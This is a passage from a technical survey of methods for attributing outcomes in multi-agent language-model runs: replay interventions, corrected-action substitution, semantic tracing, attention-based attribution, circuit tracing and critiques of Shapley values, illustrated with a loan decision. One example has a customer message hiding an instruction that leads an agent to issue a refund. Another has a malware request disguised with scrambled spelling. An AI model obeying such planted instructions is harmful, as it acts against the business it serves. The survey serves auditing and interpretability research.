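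ContextCite explains one answer from one model. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, a preprint from June, applies interventions to a whole run and looks for the step that caused a bad outcome. The run becomes a causal model of the form

s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), … , (aₙ, oₙ), y

Each a is an action the agent took, each o is the result a tool returned, and y scores the outcome from 0 to 1. The system also keeps the state s from which the agent chose each action, including its instructions and all earlier messages. It offers five interventions, shown here with examples from the loan.

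| Intervention | Example |
|---|---|
| Redraw an action from the same model in the same state | C reads the same payslip again |
| Force a particular action | C sends A €3,200 |
| Replace a tool's result | The fraud database returns no mismatch |
| Edit the history | A no longer sees C's message |
| Change the model from that step onwards | A different model replaces A |

After any of these changes, the agents make every later decision from scratch. Outcomes vary between reruns, so Shah reports each effect with a confidence interval.

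Redrawing is the basis of the method. It doesn't require anyone to know the correct action, and it measures how much the outcome depended on what the agent happened to do at that step. But redrawing an early step also redraws all the later ones. In Shah's main example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to give a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, and then issues the refund. Suppose the agent falls for the trick in 30% of fresh attempts and, once it has decided, always goes through with the refund. (These percentages are invented.)

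| Step redrawn | Reruns that end in a refund | Change from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order | 30% | −70 points |
| Decides to refund | 30% | −70 points |
| Issues the refund | 100% | 0 |

The order lookup seems as important as the decision only because redrawing it makes the agent decide again. Shah's solution is to find the *point of commitment*, the latest step at which redrawing has an effect whose confidence interval excludes zero. Here that step is the decision to refund, after which the outcome is settled.

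The step this rule selects can depend on how many reruns the auditor does. Suppose redrawing the agent's final step prevents the refund 5% of the time. Shah calculates the interval for a change in outcome with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the results. With a standard 95% bootstrap interval, at least four reruns have to end without a refund before the interval excludes zero. This happens less than 2% of the time with 20 reruns, so the rule would nearly always select the decision to refund. With 200 reruns it happens 99% of the time, so the rule would nearly always select the final step, even though that step is still a poor explanation for the refund. An auditor can avoid this by deciding in advance how large an effect has to be before it counts.

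Redrawing also can't detect a mistake that an agent makes every time. If C reads €2,300 from the blurred payslip in every rerun, and A always responds with a low mark, redrawing either step changes nothing. To find this fault, the auditor has to force the correct figure or replace the scan. A redraw is more useful for finding out whether the applicant was unlucky.

### Testing the method on planted failures

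Some failures require two mistakes, so Shah calculates Shapley values, defining v(S) as the probability of a bad outcome when the steps in S keep their original actions and the agent resamples the rest. The software estimates the Shapley values from random orders of the steps. It recalculates v(S) each time it is needed, because reusing old results would make the estimates look more certain than they are.

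Shah tested the software on artificial runs whose causes he had planted. In one, the middle of three steps was pivotal, and the point-of-commitment rule found it. In the other, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. The true total to divide was 0.91, which implies that each of those two steps went wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, since 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The two steps play symmetric roles, so the correct share for each is 0.455. The software gave them 0.44 and 0.45, and gave about 0 to the third step, which had no effect. The unrounded shares summed to 0.909.

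Redrawing the two steps one at a time would overstate their combined effect. Redrawing the earlier step also redraws the later one, so the chance of failure drops from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the later step gives an effect of 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.61, much more than there was to explain. Shah reports this kind of overcounting in his test.

These results show that the software can calculate what it is meant to calculate. They are weak evidence that it finds the causes of real failures, because they come from a small synthetic test in a single-author preprint, and the demonstrations used simulated tools. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that Shah tested only two synthetic models and did not report how often a replay reproduced the agent's original actions.

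Pakhomov and Nijkamp's own experiment shows why that figure is important. They saved 24 states from a test environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, and restored each one five times. The five copies always matched each other, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. An auditor who only compared the copies with each other would have thought the replay was perfect. The saved states left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and adding it made every copy match the original. The experiment used no language model, and the differences never changed the final grade.

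### Substituting a corrected action

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces an agent's action with a better one instead of sampling it again. A second language model reads the failed run, any error messages and the correct solution to the task. Working through the steps from the first, it proposes a small correction to each one that doesn't give away the solution, and the system reruns everything after that step. The first step whose correction turns failure into success is the *decisive error*, and the agent that took it is responsible.

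This could catch C's consistent misreading, because the analyser would know that €2,300 was wrong. It is harder to apply when nobody knows the right answer, as with an application that the bank might reasonably have accepted or refused.

AgenTracer looks for the earliest step that could have rescued the run, whereas Shah looks for the latest, so they can select different steps even when both work as intended. An analyser that knows the solution might rescue a run by improving an early step that wasn't at fault. For example, if it had the intake software add "check the income against the bank statement", the loan might go through, and the analyser would blame the intake software for C's misreading. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which scores diagnoses by replaying them, states that it gives credit for any intervention that works, which need not be the earliest cause of the failure.

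Chance can also make AgenTracer stop too early, because the published procedure reruns only once per correction. Suppose each rerun has a 30% chance of success regardless of the correction. The procedure would then select one of the first five steps 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83), even if none of them contained an error.

Zhang and colleagues also created failures by corrupting a step in a successful run, so that they knew where the fault was. They collected more than 2,000 labelled examples from both kinds of run and trained a smaller model to find decisive errors by reading a log. Feedback from this model improved existing teams of agents by 4.8% to 14.2%. That is good evidence that its advice helps with repairs, but a team can benefit from a suggestion that doesn't identify the original mistake.

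### Replacing one message

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents C3, a method for measuring how much a particular message affected the result. C3 restores the run to the moment before the message and asks the same agent for several alternatives. It then continues the run several times from each alternative and compares the average result for each.

For example, suppose a planner writes four alternative plans and the rest of the team attempts the task four times with each. The plans succeed in 100%, 75%, 25% and 0% of attempts. Each plan's value is its success rate minus the average success rate of the other three, so the first plan's value is 1 − 0.33, or +0.67. The other values are +0.33, −0.33 and −0.67.

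Removing the planner would measure something different from replacing its plan. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses removal for a team of two by having the second agent solve the problem alone, then subtracting that score from the team's. Suppose the team scores 0.2 without a plan, 0.5 with the plan it received, and 0.7 with the planner's usual plans. Removal gives the planner a credit of +0.3, while C3 gives this plan −0.2. A manager deciding whether to keep the planner needs the +0.3, while an auditor investigating why this run went badly needs the −0.2. Chen and colleagues prove that extra reruns don't reduce the difference between the two credits, because removal puts the later agents in a situation that the planner's real messages would never create.

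C3's results are unbiased only if the log contains everything that affects the rest of the run, or if the system can use the right probabilities to redraw whatever is missing. The fraud service that counts recent lookups would violate this condition, because restoring the messages wouldn't restore the count.

The main test used two small models that solved mathematics problems together, one writing a plan and the other a solution. C3 ranked the plans by running four continuations of each, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with a separate ranking based on 16 continuations. Two rankings based on 16 continuations had a correlation of 0.73, so there was little room for improvement. A model trained on the same runs to predict the value of each plan reached only 0.29. This is the strongest evidence here for running the alternatives instead of estimating their value, although it comes from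 a short chain and from tasks with answers that a program can check.

The advantage shrinks in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the continuations in half and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives for the first message in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten, which is no better than chance. With ten agents, the alternatives barely differed in their effect on the final answer, and the random variation between reruns was about twice as large as with two. By the paper's figures, ranking the alternatives as consistently as in the two-agent chain would require more than 200 continuations of each, instead of four.

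## The case for reading influence from a single run

An auditor who reruns a decision with something changed learns about a run that never took place. Suppose the bank's software calls a backup document reader whenever C fails to send A an income figure, and the backup would also have misread the blurred payslip as €2,300. If the auditor reruns the case without C's message, A gets the same wrong figure from the backup and the bank still refuses the loan. The test therefore finds that C had no influence, even though the figure A used in the original decision came from C and the backup never ran that day.

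The alternative is to trace influence through what the agents wrote, reused and computed in the run under investigation. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives two further reasons for doing this: reruns are expensive, and changing one message can lead every later agent to write something different, so a rerun may have little in common with the original conversation.

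A log's parent links are too coarse for this kind of tracing, so the method needs a more detailed graph.

### Tracing units of meaning

Jiang and colleagues need a scoring guide that breaks the final output into parts and gives each part a number of points. Their method works backwards from those parts:

1. Find the parts of the output that gained or lost points.
2. Trace each part back through the messages. A language model splits the text into units of meaning and labels each unit as new, carried over from an earlier message (perhaps in other words), or derived from one or more earlier units.
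3. Draw a link to each unit from its sources, and assign the link to the agent that wrote the unit.
4. For each scored part, list the sets of agents whose links are enough to produce it.
5. Delete every set that contains a smaller sufficient set.
6. Divide the part's points by Shapley's rule, and add up the points each agent receives.

The paper illustrates this with five agents. Agent 1 states a background fact, and agent 2 supplies a key piece of evidence. Agent 3 rewords that evidence as a prompt. Agent 4 writes a longer summary from the fact and the evidence, and agent 5 writes the scored answer from the evidence alone.

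Tracing might produce two sufficient sets, {2, 5} and {2, 3, 5}, because one route to the answer runs through agent 3's rewording. Agents 2 and 5 are enough without agent 3, so the larger set goes. Both remaining agents are necessary, so each gets half the points and the other three get nothing. (The paper's formal definition draws links only to units that have a source, which would leave nobody owning agent 2's new evidence. The example treats new content as a link from nothing, and the result depends on this.)

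The graph also settles whether A would still have objected without C's message, which the Shapley axioms leave open in the case with three objections. If the graph shows that A derived its objection from C's income figure, the sufficient sets are {A, C} and {A, B, C}. The second is redundant, so C's share is a half. If A derived its objection from missed repayments alone, the sets are {A, B} and {A, C}, and C's share is a sixth.

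A medical case from the paper shows how the points add up when an output has several parts. The diagnosis is worth 10 points and the prescription 20. (The agents' names are invented.)

| Agent | What it did | Diagnosis | Prescription | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | Listed the patient's details and symptoms | 1.67 | 6.67 | 8.33 |
| Analyst | Inferred the diagnosis and a reduced dose from the list | 1.67 | 6.67 | 8.33 |
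| Direct reader | Reached the same diagnosis from the original conversation | 6.67 | 0 | 6.67 |
| Prescriber | Combined the diagnosis and the dose | 0 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

The direct reader gets most of the 10 points for the diagnosis because it could support the diagnosis alone, whereas the extractor and analyst needed each other. It gets no points for the prescription because the prescription also required the reduced dose, which came from the extractor and analyst, and those two could supply the diagnosis as well.

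### How well the shares hold up

Jiang and colleagues compared the shares they got from tracing with exact Shapley values on 50 medical questions. Three agents worked on separate parts of each question, and the system then merged their answers. Calculating the exact values meant scoring all seven combinations of answers, which took an average of 95.9 language model calls per question. Tracing took 13.7, or 85.7% fewer. Its ranking of the agents had a correlation of 0.814 with the exact ranking, compared with 0.575 for leave-one-out effects and 0.479 for a language model that estimated the shares directly.

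This was a favourable test because the agents didn't read each other's work. A rerun had no conversation to change, and the exact method only had to rescore combinations of fixed answers. The results support tracing as an efficient approximation where Shapley values are already well defined. They are weaker evidence about agents that respond to one another, the case where reruns cause the most trouble. In a version with four agents, the saving rose to 93.3% but the correlation dropped to 0.665.

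Some of the errors would matter to a bank. In one case, two agents both identified a patient's ulcers as leishmaniasis. The scoring guide gave points for raising the disease as a possibility, and the analysing model didn't count the agent that stated it as a fact, so the other agent got all 7 points instead of half. In another case, none of the three agents clearly opposed an unproven treatment. They should have shared a 9-point penalty equally, but the method gave all of it to the agent that had called the treatment a last resort. Tracing has trouble with omissions because they leave no text to trace. If the bank refused a loan because nobody compared the payslip with the bank statement, no sentence in the log would contain the mistake.

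For agents that do build on each other's work, Jiang and colleagues had no exact shares to compare with, so they planted false information in one agent's output at a time and measured how far the team's score dropped. Across four kinds of task, the correlation between shares and drops averaged 0.868 for medium and severe falsehoods, 0.612 for mild ones, and 0.810 when they removed the agent. Each correlation compares rankings of only five agents, based on their average results, and one of the five just passes text along. If two neighbouring agents swap places, a perfect correlation drops to 0.9, so these figures are less precise than they look.

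Some agents contributed little but could do a lot of damage. In the medical-safety task, the agent that chose the patient's next step had 22% of the credit, but its removal accounted for 78% of the combined drop in score. In a separate test, a final agent merged and formatted the answers of several specialists working in parallel. Its share of the credit was very low, but a small merging or formatting error could make the team's score collapse. Similarly, the software that writes the bank's letters contributes nothing to the decision, but it could send a refused applicant a letter saying they have the loan. A bank therefore shouldn't stop monitoring an agent because its share is low.

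### Reused content may have had no influence

Suppose A writes "Income €2,300, three missed repayments, mark 40." A has reused C's income figure, but it might have given 40 at any income. A may also become stricter because C describes the payslip in a suspicious tone, even if A repeats nothing C wrote. Links based on reused content can therefore be false or missing, like the arrows drawn from a log.

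Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no unique true graph, and that a language model judges which links exist. They suggest a stricter criterion, under which a source supports a unit of meaning if

p(unit | full context) − p(unit | context without the source) ≥ δ

Here p is the probability that the agent writes the unit, and δ is the smallest drop that counts. Applying this to every link would require the reruns they want to avoid, so they rely on the language model's judgement and check a sample.

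That judgement varies a lot between models. When Jiang and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Flash-Lite as the analyser, the two graphs shared only about 6% of their links. One model may treat a patient's bleeding risk and the reduced dose as a single unit, for example, while another separates them. The overlap rose to 61% when the researchers compared only which agents the links belonged to, and the two rankings of agents had a correlation of 0.83. So a manager comparing agents could probably rely on the ranking, but an applicant disputing whether the income figure affected A's mark might get a different answer depending on the analyser.

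To check individual links, Jiang and colleagues took one link from each of 160 runs and reran only the agent that had written the unit. They ran it three times each with the original context, a context without the sources, and a reworded version of the original with the same content. The unit appeared in 96% of attempts with the original context and 96% with the reworded one, but only 2% without the sources. By their criteria, 149 of the 160 links passed.

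That is good evidence that most of the links were real, and it requires far less work than rerunning whole conversations. The same check would help with the payslip, because the auditor could delete the income figure from A's context and see whether A still gives 40. But the check can't find links that the analyser missed, such as the second diagnosis of leishmaniasis. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also wrote the new outputs, edited the contexts and judged the results, so its weaknesses could have affected all three steps.

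The check also narrows the disagreement with people who favour reruns, since both sides now treat removal as evidence of influence. Even the shares describe hypothetical teams, because the method works out by logic which agents would have been sufficient. It assumes that nobody would have stepped in for a missing agent, so it gives C credit for the wrong income figure despite the backup reader. That assumption is right for tracing where the figure came from, but not for predicting whether the applicant would have got the loan without C.

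Others use graphs to find mistakes without dividing credit. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) turns a failed run into a graph, which an agent then navigates to look for the critical error. Across several models, richer representations of the run led to more accurate diagnoses. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) instead embeds traceable information in the text as the agents generate it. This helps establish which agent produced a passage, but not whether the passage affected the decision.

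### Reading attention weights

An auditor with access to the model behind A can look inside it for evidence of influence. Most language models contain many *attention heads*. Each time the model writes a token, every head assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and these weights determine how much information the head takes from each one. The model already computes these weights during the run, so it seems natural to read them as influence.

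Simply averaging the weights over all the heads works for some models and fails badly for others. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, show why with a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game. One head concentrated on the three field-goal distances in the report, while two others concentrated on unrelated words. Their method, AT2, therefore gives each head its own coefficient θ:

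influence of a source = θ₁ × (attention from head 1) + θ₂ × (attention from head 2) + …

Suppose head 1 gives the payslip a weight of 0.6 and the bank statement 0.2, while head 2 gives them 0.1 and 0.7. Averaging makes the bank statement look more important, by 0.45 to 0.35. If head 1 has a coefficient of 0.9 and head 2 has 0.1, the payslip comes out ahead by 0.55 to 0.25. (These numbers are invented.)

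To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and removed random sets of tokens from each one 32 times. They then adjusted the coefficients until the scores predicted how each removal would change the probability of the original output. Training takes about as much computation as running the model 64,000 times, but attributing a new output then takes less than half the time of a single run. Methods that remove text again for every output need at least 32 runs for similar accuracy. Coefficients learned from general examples worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, so a bank might not need to train them on its own loan files. But the tests used small models, the largest with 8 billion parameters.

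AT2 computes its scores from a single run, but the scores are meaningful only because AT2 was trained on data from reruns. They predict the effect of removing a source. Like ContextCite's weights, they measure a source's influence, not its support for a statement, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues treat separately as *corroborative attribution*.

*Contribution Weights* (2026) tests another way to improve on raw attention, by also considering the size and direction of what each token adds to the result. The method predicted each token's importance better than raw attention for every model and dataset in the study.

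Both methods need the model's internal values, which a bank normally can't get for a model it uses through a provider's service. It could run the same text through an open model instead, but *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) suggests that this would be unreliable. On a set of yes-or-no questions, every pair of models agreed less about which sentences mattered than about the answers. The median agreement score was 0.451 when the researchers removed sentences and 0.168 when they removed single words. An open model might well give the same answer as A for different reasons.

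### Following the computation inside a model

Attention weights indicate where a model took information from, but not how it used that information. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues use an *attribution graph* to try to map the steps the model took.

Between its attention layers, a language model has blocks of artificial neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a substitute that imitates the blocks using *features*, of which only a few are active at once. Many of these correspond to a recognisable concept, such as "a number ending in 6". For a particular prompt, the graph connects the input tokens to the active features and the features to the output. The strength of each link is

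strength = activation of the source × weight of the connection

The strengths of the links into a feature add up to its total input because the researchers hold the attention weights fixed at their values in the original run. This makes each feature's input a weighted sum, like the bank's score.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph showed one path estimating the approximate size of the sum and another working out the last digit from 6 and 9. The two paths combined to give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, which has the right first digit but the wrong last digit, as we would expect from the graph if the two paths are separate.

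But the graph describes the substitute, an imperfect copy of the original model. In a small test model, the best substitute chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts, excluding prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. To explain a particular output, Ameisen and colleagues add a correction for all of the substitute's errors. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the corrected substitute matches the original exactly only on that input.

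The corrections appear in the graph as *error nodes*, which affect later steps but are themselves unexplained. In one of the paper's example graphs, 61% of the influence on the output led back to the input tokens and 39% began at error nodes. To make a graph readable, the standard settings remove about nine tenths of its nodes, which reduces the amount of behaviour it explains by a further 20%. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes for the scrambled text were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

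Because the graph holds attention fixed, it also can't show why the model attends to one part of the text over another. The model correctly answered "B" when asked to choose the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced this answer to features near option B but didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right, because that step depended on where the attention heads attended. A graph of C's misreading might similarly trace it to one line of the payslip without showing why C used that line.

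Ameisen and colleagues treat the graphs as hypotheses, which they test by changing features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature on the second. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good a few layers later but much worse after many layers.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) lets other researchers build these graphs for open models, and describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. *ADAG* (2026) tries to reduce the reliance on a trained substitute and on human interpretation by building its graphs from the model's own neurons and using software to group and describe them. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that also processes images, but human experts still derive the final circuit.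 *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies circuit tracing to selected tokens in a model's written reasoning.

An attribution graph normally explains one token, but the loan decision involved several models and many messages. To trace the payslip error with these graphs, an auditor would need one for the "2,300" in C's message and another for A's mark of 40. Only the log could connect the two, by showing that A received the figure C wrote.

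## Whether one number per input can express joint influence

The methods described so far give four different answers about a single loan refusal. The bank refuses a loan if A objects and at least one of B and C does too, and in this case all three objected.

| Measure | A | B | C | Sum | What B's number means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley share | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 | B completes the refusal in one of the six possible orders |
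| Scaled Banzhaf share | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | B holds one of the five deciding positions |
| Leave-one-out effect | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | The bank would still have refused without B's objection |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | B's objection would become decisive after one other change |

All four rows are correct, but they measure different things. They follow from one fully known rule, so a better log or more reruns wouldn't make them agree. An applicant planning an appeal needs the leave-one-out effects, because A's objection is the only one that would reverse the refusal if overturned alone. A manager adding up a month of refusals needs the Shapley shares, which count each refusal exactly once. The Banzhaf shares treat the other agents' objections as coin tosses, which suits someone choosing the rule before any applications arrive. An investigator deciding whether to question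 B might prefer the degree of responsibility, since it doesn't drop to zero just because C also objected.

A number from one row should not be used to answer the question in another row. For example, the applicant would still have been refused the loan without B's objection, so B's share of 1/6 is not the probability that the applicant would have got the loan without it.

People often have one of these questions in mind without saying so. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) discuss an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton. A beetle grows unusually long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. This rule has the same form as the loan rule, with temperature in place of A. Lipton argued that people prefer to explain the long wings by the temperature, because neither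 mutation was necessary. If the beetle has both mutations, that preference matches the leave-one-out row. Kumar and colleagues conclude that dividing the result among all three causes conflicts with how people explain things.

### Different rules with the same shares

Suppose two agents, A and B, both object and the bank refuses. The rule might require both objections to refuse, or only one.

| Rule for refusing | Shapley shares of A and B | Leave-one-out effects of A and B |
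|---|---|---|
| Both must object | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 1 |
| Either may object | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 and 0 |

The applicant can get the loan by overturning either objection under the first rule, but has to overturn both under the second. The Shapley shares are the same under both rules, so an applicant who received only those wouldn't know which rule applied. The leave-one-out effects distinguish these two rules, but they are 0 and 0 both under the second rule and when the bank refuses everyone and ignores both agents.

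The shares represent the agents' influence even less well under a third rule. Suppose the bank sends an application to a loan officer only when the agents disagree, meaning that exactly one objects. Here both object, so no officer sees the application. If a referral counts as 1 and the baseline is that neither agent objects, A adds 1 when its objection comes first and −1 when it comes second. These average to a Shapley value of 0, and B's is 0 for the same reason, even though withdrawing either objection alone would have sent the application to an officer.

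Any method whose shares add up and treat A and B alike has to give this answer. There is no referral when neither agent objects and none when both do, so the total to divide is zero, and equal shares of zero are zero. (With random answers in place of missing ones, each share would be −1/4, so the result also depends on the baseline.)

Using one number per agent loses some information about a decision rule unless the rule has a simple form, such as a weighted sum. Once an auditor has fixed the outcome when no agent objects, a rule for three agents still has seven outcomes to specify, one for each combination of objections. A rule for ten agents has 1,023.

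### What attributions can't reveal about small changes

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that one number per input can lose all the information needed to answer some questions. The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output at the baseline. It is linear, in the paper's sense, if, whenever the model is a sum of one function for each input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

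The proof constructs different models that such a method cannot distinguish. Suppose a lender's score depends only on income. The applicant earns €2,300 a month and the baseline is €3,000. The table gives the scores from four invented models, whose scores vary linearly between the incomes shown.

| | Score at €2,200 | Score at €2,300 | Score at €2,400 | Score at €3,000 | Attribution to income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
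| Model 1 | 50 | 52 | 54 | 60 | −8 |
| Model 2 | 54 | 52 | 50 | 60 | −8 |
| Model 3 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 60 | −8 |
| Model 4 | 50 | 52 | 54 | 40 | +12 |

Income is the only input, so by completeness its attribution must equal the applicant's score minus the baseline score. The first three models all give −8, although a small raise would help the applicant under model 1, hurt them under model 2 and make no difference under model 3. Model 4 gives the same scores as model 1 at and around the applicant's income, but its attribution has the opposite sign. An opponent could produce any attribution by changing the model's score at €3,000, without changing its scores near €2,300. Linearity extends the argument to models with more inputs.

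The theorem has two conditions. First, the input must be able to vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the baseline must include values outside the range the auditor is asking about. Second, the possible models must include ones that combine the local behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as moderately sized neural networks can.

Suppose an auditor has to decide from the attributions alone whether the score rises or falls with income around the applicant's level. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the auditor's worst-case chance of recognising a rising model and worst-case chance of recognising a falling one add up to at most 1. An auditor who ignored the attributions and tossed a coin would get exactly 1.

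An auditor therefore can't rely on attributions to predict what a change in one input would do. A positive attribution doesn't show that raising the input would raise the score, and a zero attribution doesn't show that the model ignores the input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite the example of a study of entry requirements for cancer trials, in which Ruishan Liu and others took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a requirement had no effect on the measure of patients' survival.

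The theorem doesn't affect the bank's weighted score, because the auditor already knows the score's form. It also wouldn't apply if the lender had built its model so that more income never lowers the score, since that excludes model 2. It doesn't cover yes-or-no objections, which can't vary continuously, though the two-agent rules show that such objections have other problems.

Bilodeau and colleagues give evidence that the bad cases in the worst-case result aren't rare. If they were, the result could be harmless. One test uses a very simple family of models, axⁿ − x, where n is fixed and a is drawn at random from a bell curve. For the input and baselines they chose, the sign of the attribution differs 25% to 50% of the time from the direction in which the output is moving.

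They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. For 20 examples from each dataset, they tested whether attributions could reveal which direction of change in an input would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. They considered changes of up to 10% of the input's range in either direction. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On the non-image datasets, simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example sometimes did much better. On images, every method was near chance.

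### Attributions that mislead about a single case

Kumar and colleagues reach similar conclusions with examples small enough to check by hand. In one, a person's score is 2 − (x − 1)², and x averages 0 across the population with a variance of 1. The average score is therefore 0. Somebody with x = 1 scores 2, so the attribution to x is +2. Any change in x would lower this person's score, because 2 is the maximum, but the person might conclude from the positive attribution that a higher x would help.

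In another example, the model multiplies its inputs. If the inputs are independent and each averages zero, SHAP gives them equal shares, whatever their values. When the inputs are 10, 1 and 1, the output is 10 and each input gets 3⅓. But adding 1 to the first input raises the output only to 11, while adding 1 to either of the others raises it to 20.

Adding a redundant input changes the shares, just as copying an agent did. Suppose a model needs both a person's work history and a sensitive fact about them, so each gets ½. If the auditor adds a postcode that perfectly matches the sensitive fact, and SHAP treats the postcode and the fact as revealing each other, work history gets 2/3 and the other two get 1/6 each. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore report different influence for the sensitive fact.

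Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) judge attributions by a stricter standard in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They look for minimal sufficient sets, which are groups of inputs that guarantee the prediction but would no longer do so if any input were removed. An input is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one such set. They found cases where an irrelevant input had a non-zero Shapley value, and others where a relevant input had a value of zero.

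One of their small classifiers can describe a lender. The lender approves employed applicants if their salary is high enough and self-employed applicants if their profits are high enough. It therefore refuses an employed applicant who has a low salary and a profitable business on the side. Employment and salary are enough to guarantee the refusal, and profits are irrelevant.

If each yes-or-no input is equally likely to be yes or no, the lender approves half of all applicants. The Shapley values must then add up to −1/2, the drop from that average to this applicant's result of 0. They are −1/4 for employment, −3/8 for salary and +1/8 for profits. Profits therefore have a nonzero value even though the lender's rule doesn't use them for employed applicants.

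The credit comes from averaging over people whose employment is unknown. If we know only that someone's profits are high, their chance of approval rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The +1/8 is therefore a defensible measure of how information about the applicant shifts the expected result, but it is misleading as an explanation of why the lender refused this person, and a refused applicant will probably read it as one.

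*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) uses a decision tree with four inputs to argue that an irrelevant input can even rank above a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that this can happen for yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs, but leaves open which kinds of function have the problem and how common they are. It can't happen under the loan rule, because an extra objection never helps the applicant. Leave-one-out effects do badly under that rule by the same standard, because B and C both have an effect of zero even though B belongs to the minimal sufficient set {A, B} and C belongs to {A, C}.

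Huang and Marques-Silva propose scoring inputs by listing all the minimal sufficient sets, which guarantees that irrelevant inputs score zero. They acknowledge that this would be difficult for complex models.

Defenders of Shapley values can respond to most of these examples by saying that somebody used the number for the wrong purpose. Kumar and colleagues cite evidence that such misuse is common. Kaur and others observed and surveyed data scientists using SHAP software. Many misunderstood what the values represented but still relied on them to decide whether a model was ready to use. Weerts and others found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct. A bank that sends shares to its staff therefore can't assume that they will use them only for the purposes they suit.

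### Naming the question and testing it

Bilodeau and colleagues' own solution is to decide what the auditor needs to know, then query the model directly. To find out whether the score depends on an input near the applicant's value, the auditor changes that input at random many times and checks whether the score ever moves by more than some threshold. This never flags an input that has no effect. With n tests, the chance of catching one that does is

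1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the change in output that counts, δ is the largest change in the input, and L limits how fast the output can change. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a change of up to 5% in the input can move the output by 1%, and the output can't change faster than the input. Then each test has a 40% chance of success by this formula, and five tests would catch the effect 92% of the time.

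The number of tests needed rises steeply when several inputs may matter only in combination. For ten inputs and the same thresholds, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests would give a detection rate of over 90%. They warn that their test, which is designed to be reliable, may be inefficient for models with more structure.

Direct testing is the better choice for the payslip, since the auditor can run A with the correct income. It helps less when an auditor has 40 messages and suspects none of them. Those messages form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, so the auditor needs a way to find the combinations worth testing.

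### Giving joint effects their own numbers

Another response to the critics is to keep assigning numbers but stop forcing each joint effect onto individual agents. *Möbius coefficients* do this by giving every combination of agents its own number, which measures what the combination adds beyond all the smaller combinations inside it. For two agents, the coefficient is

m(A and B) = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(nobody)

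and for a set S of any size it is

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

where the sum covers every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself. Adding up the coefficients of all the subsets of S gives v(S) again, so the full list loses nothing.

For the loan rule, the coefficients are 1 for A and B, 1 for A and C, −1 for all three agents, and 0 for every other combination. These are the same three parts that determined the Shapley shares. If each letter stands for 1 when that agent objects and 0 when it doesn't, the rule is

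refusal = AB + AC − ABC

The last term prevents double counting. When all three agents object, AB and AC would otherwise count the same refusal twice.

*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas et al., 2024) gives formulas for computing Shapley and Banzhaf values from these coefficients. The coefficients also determine leave-one-out effects, because removing an agent removes every term that contains it. The three measures differ only in how much of each joint effect they credit to each agent involved.

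| | Shapley | Banzhaf, unscaled | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit per agent for a joint effect of 1 among s agents | 1/s | 1/2^(s − 1) | 1 |
| A | 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3 | 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 |
| B (and likewise C) | 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 | 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

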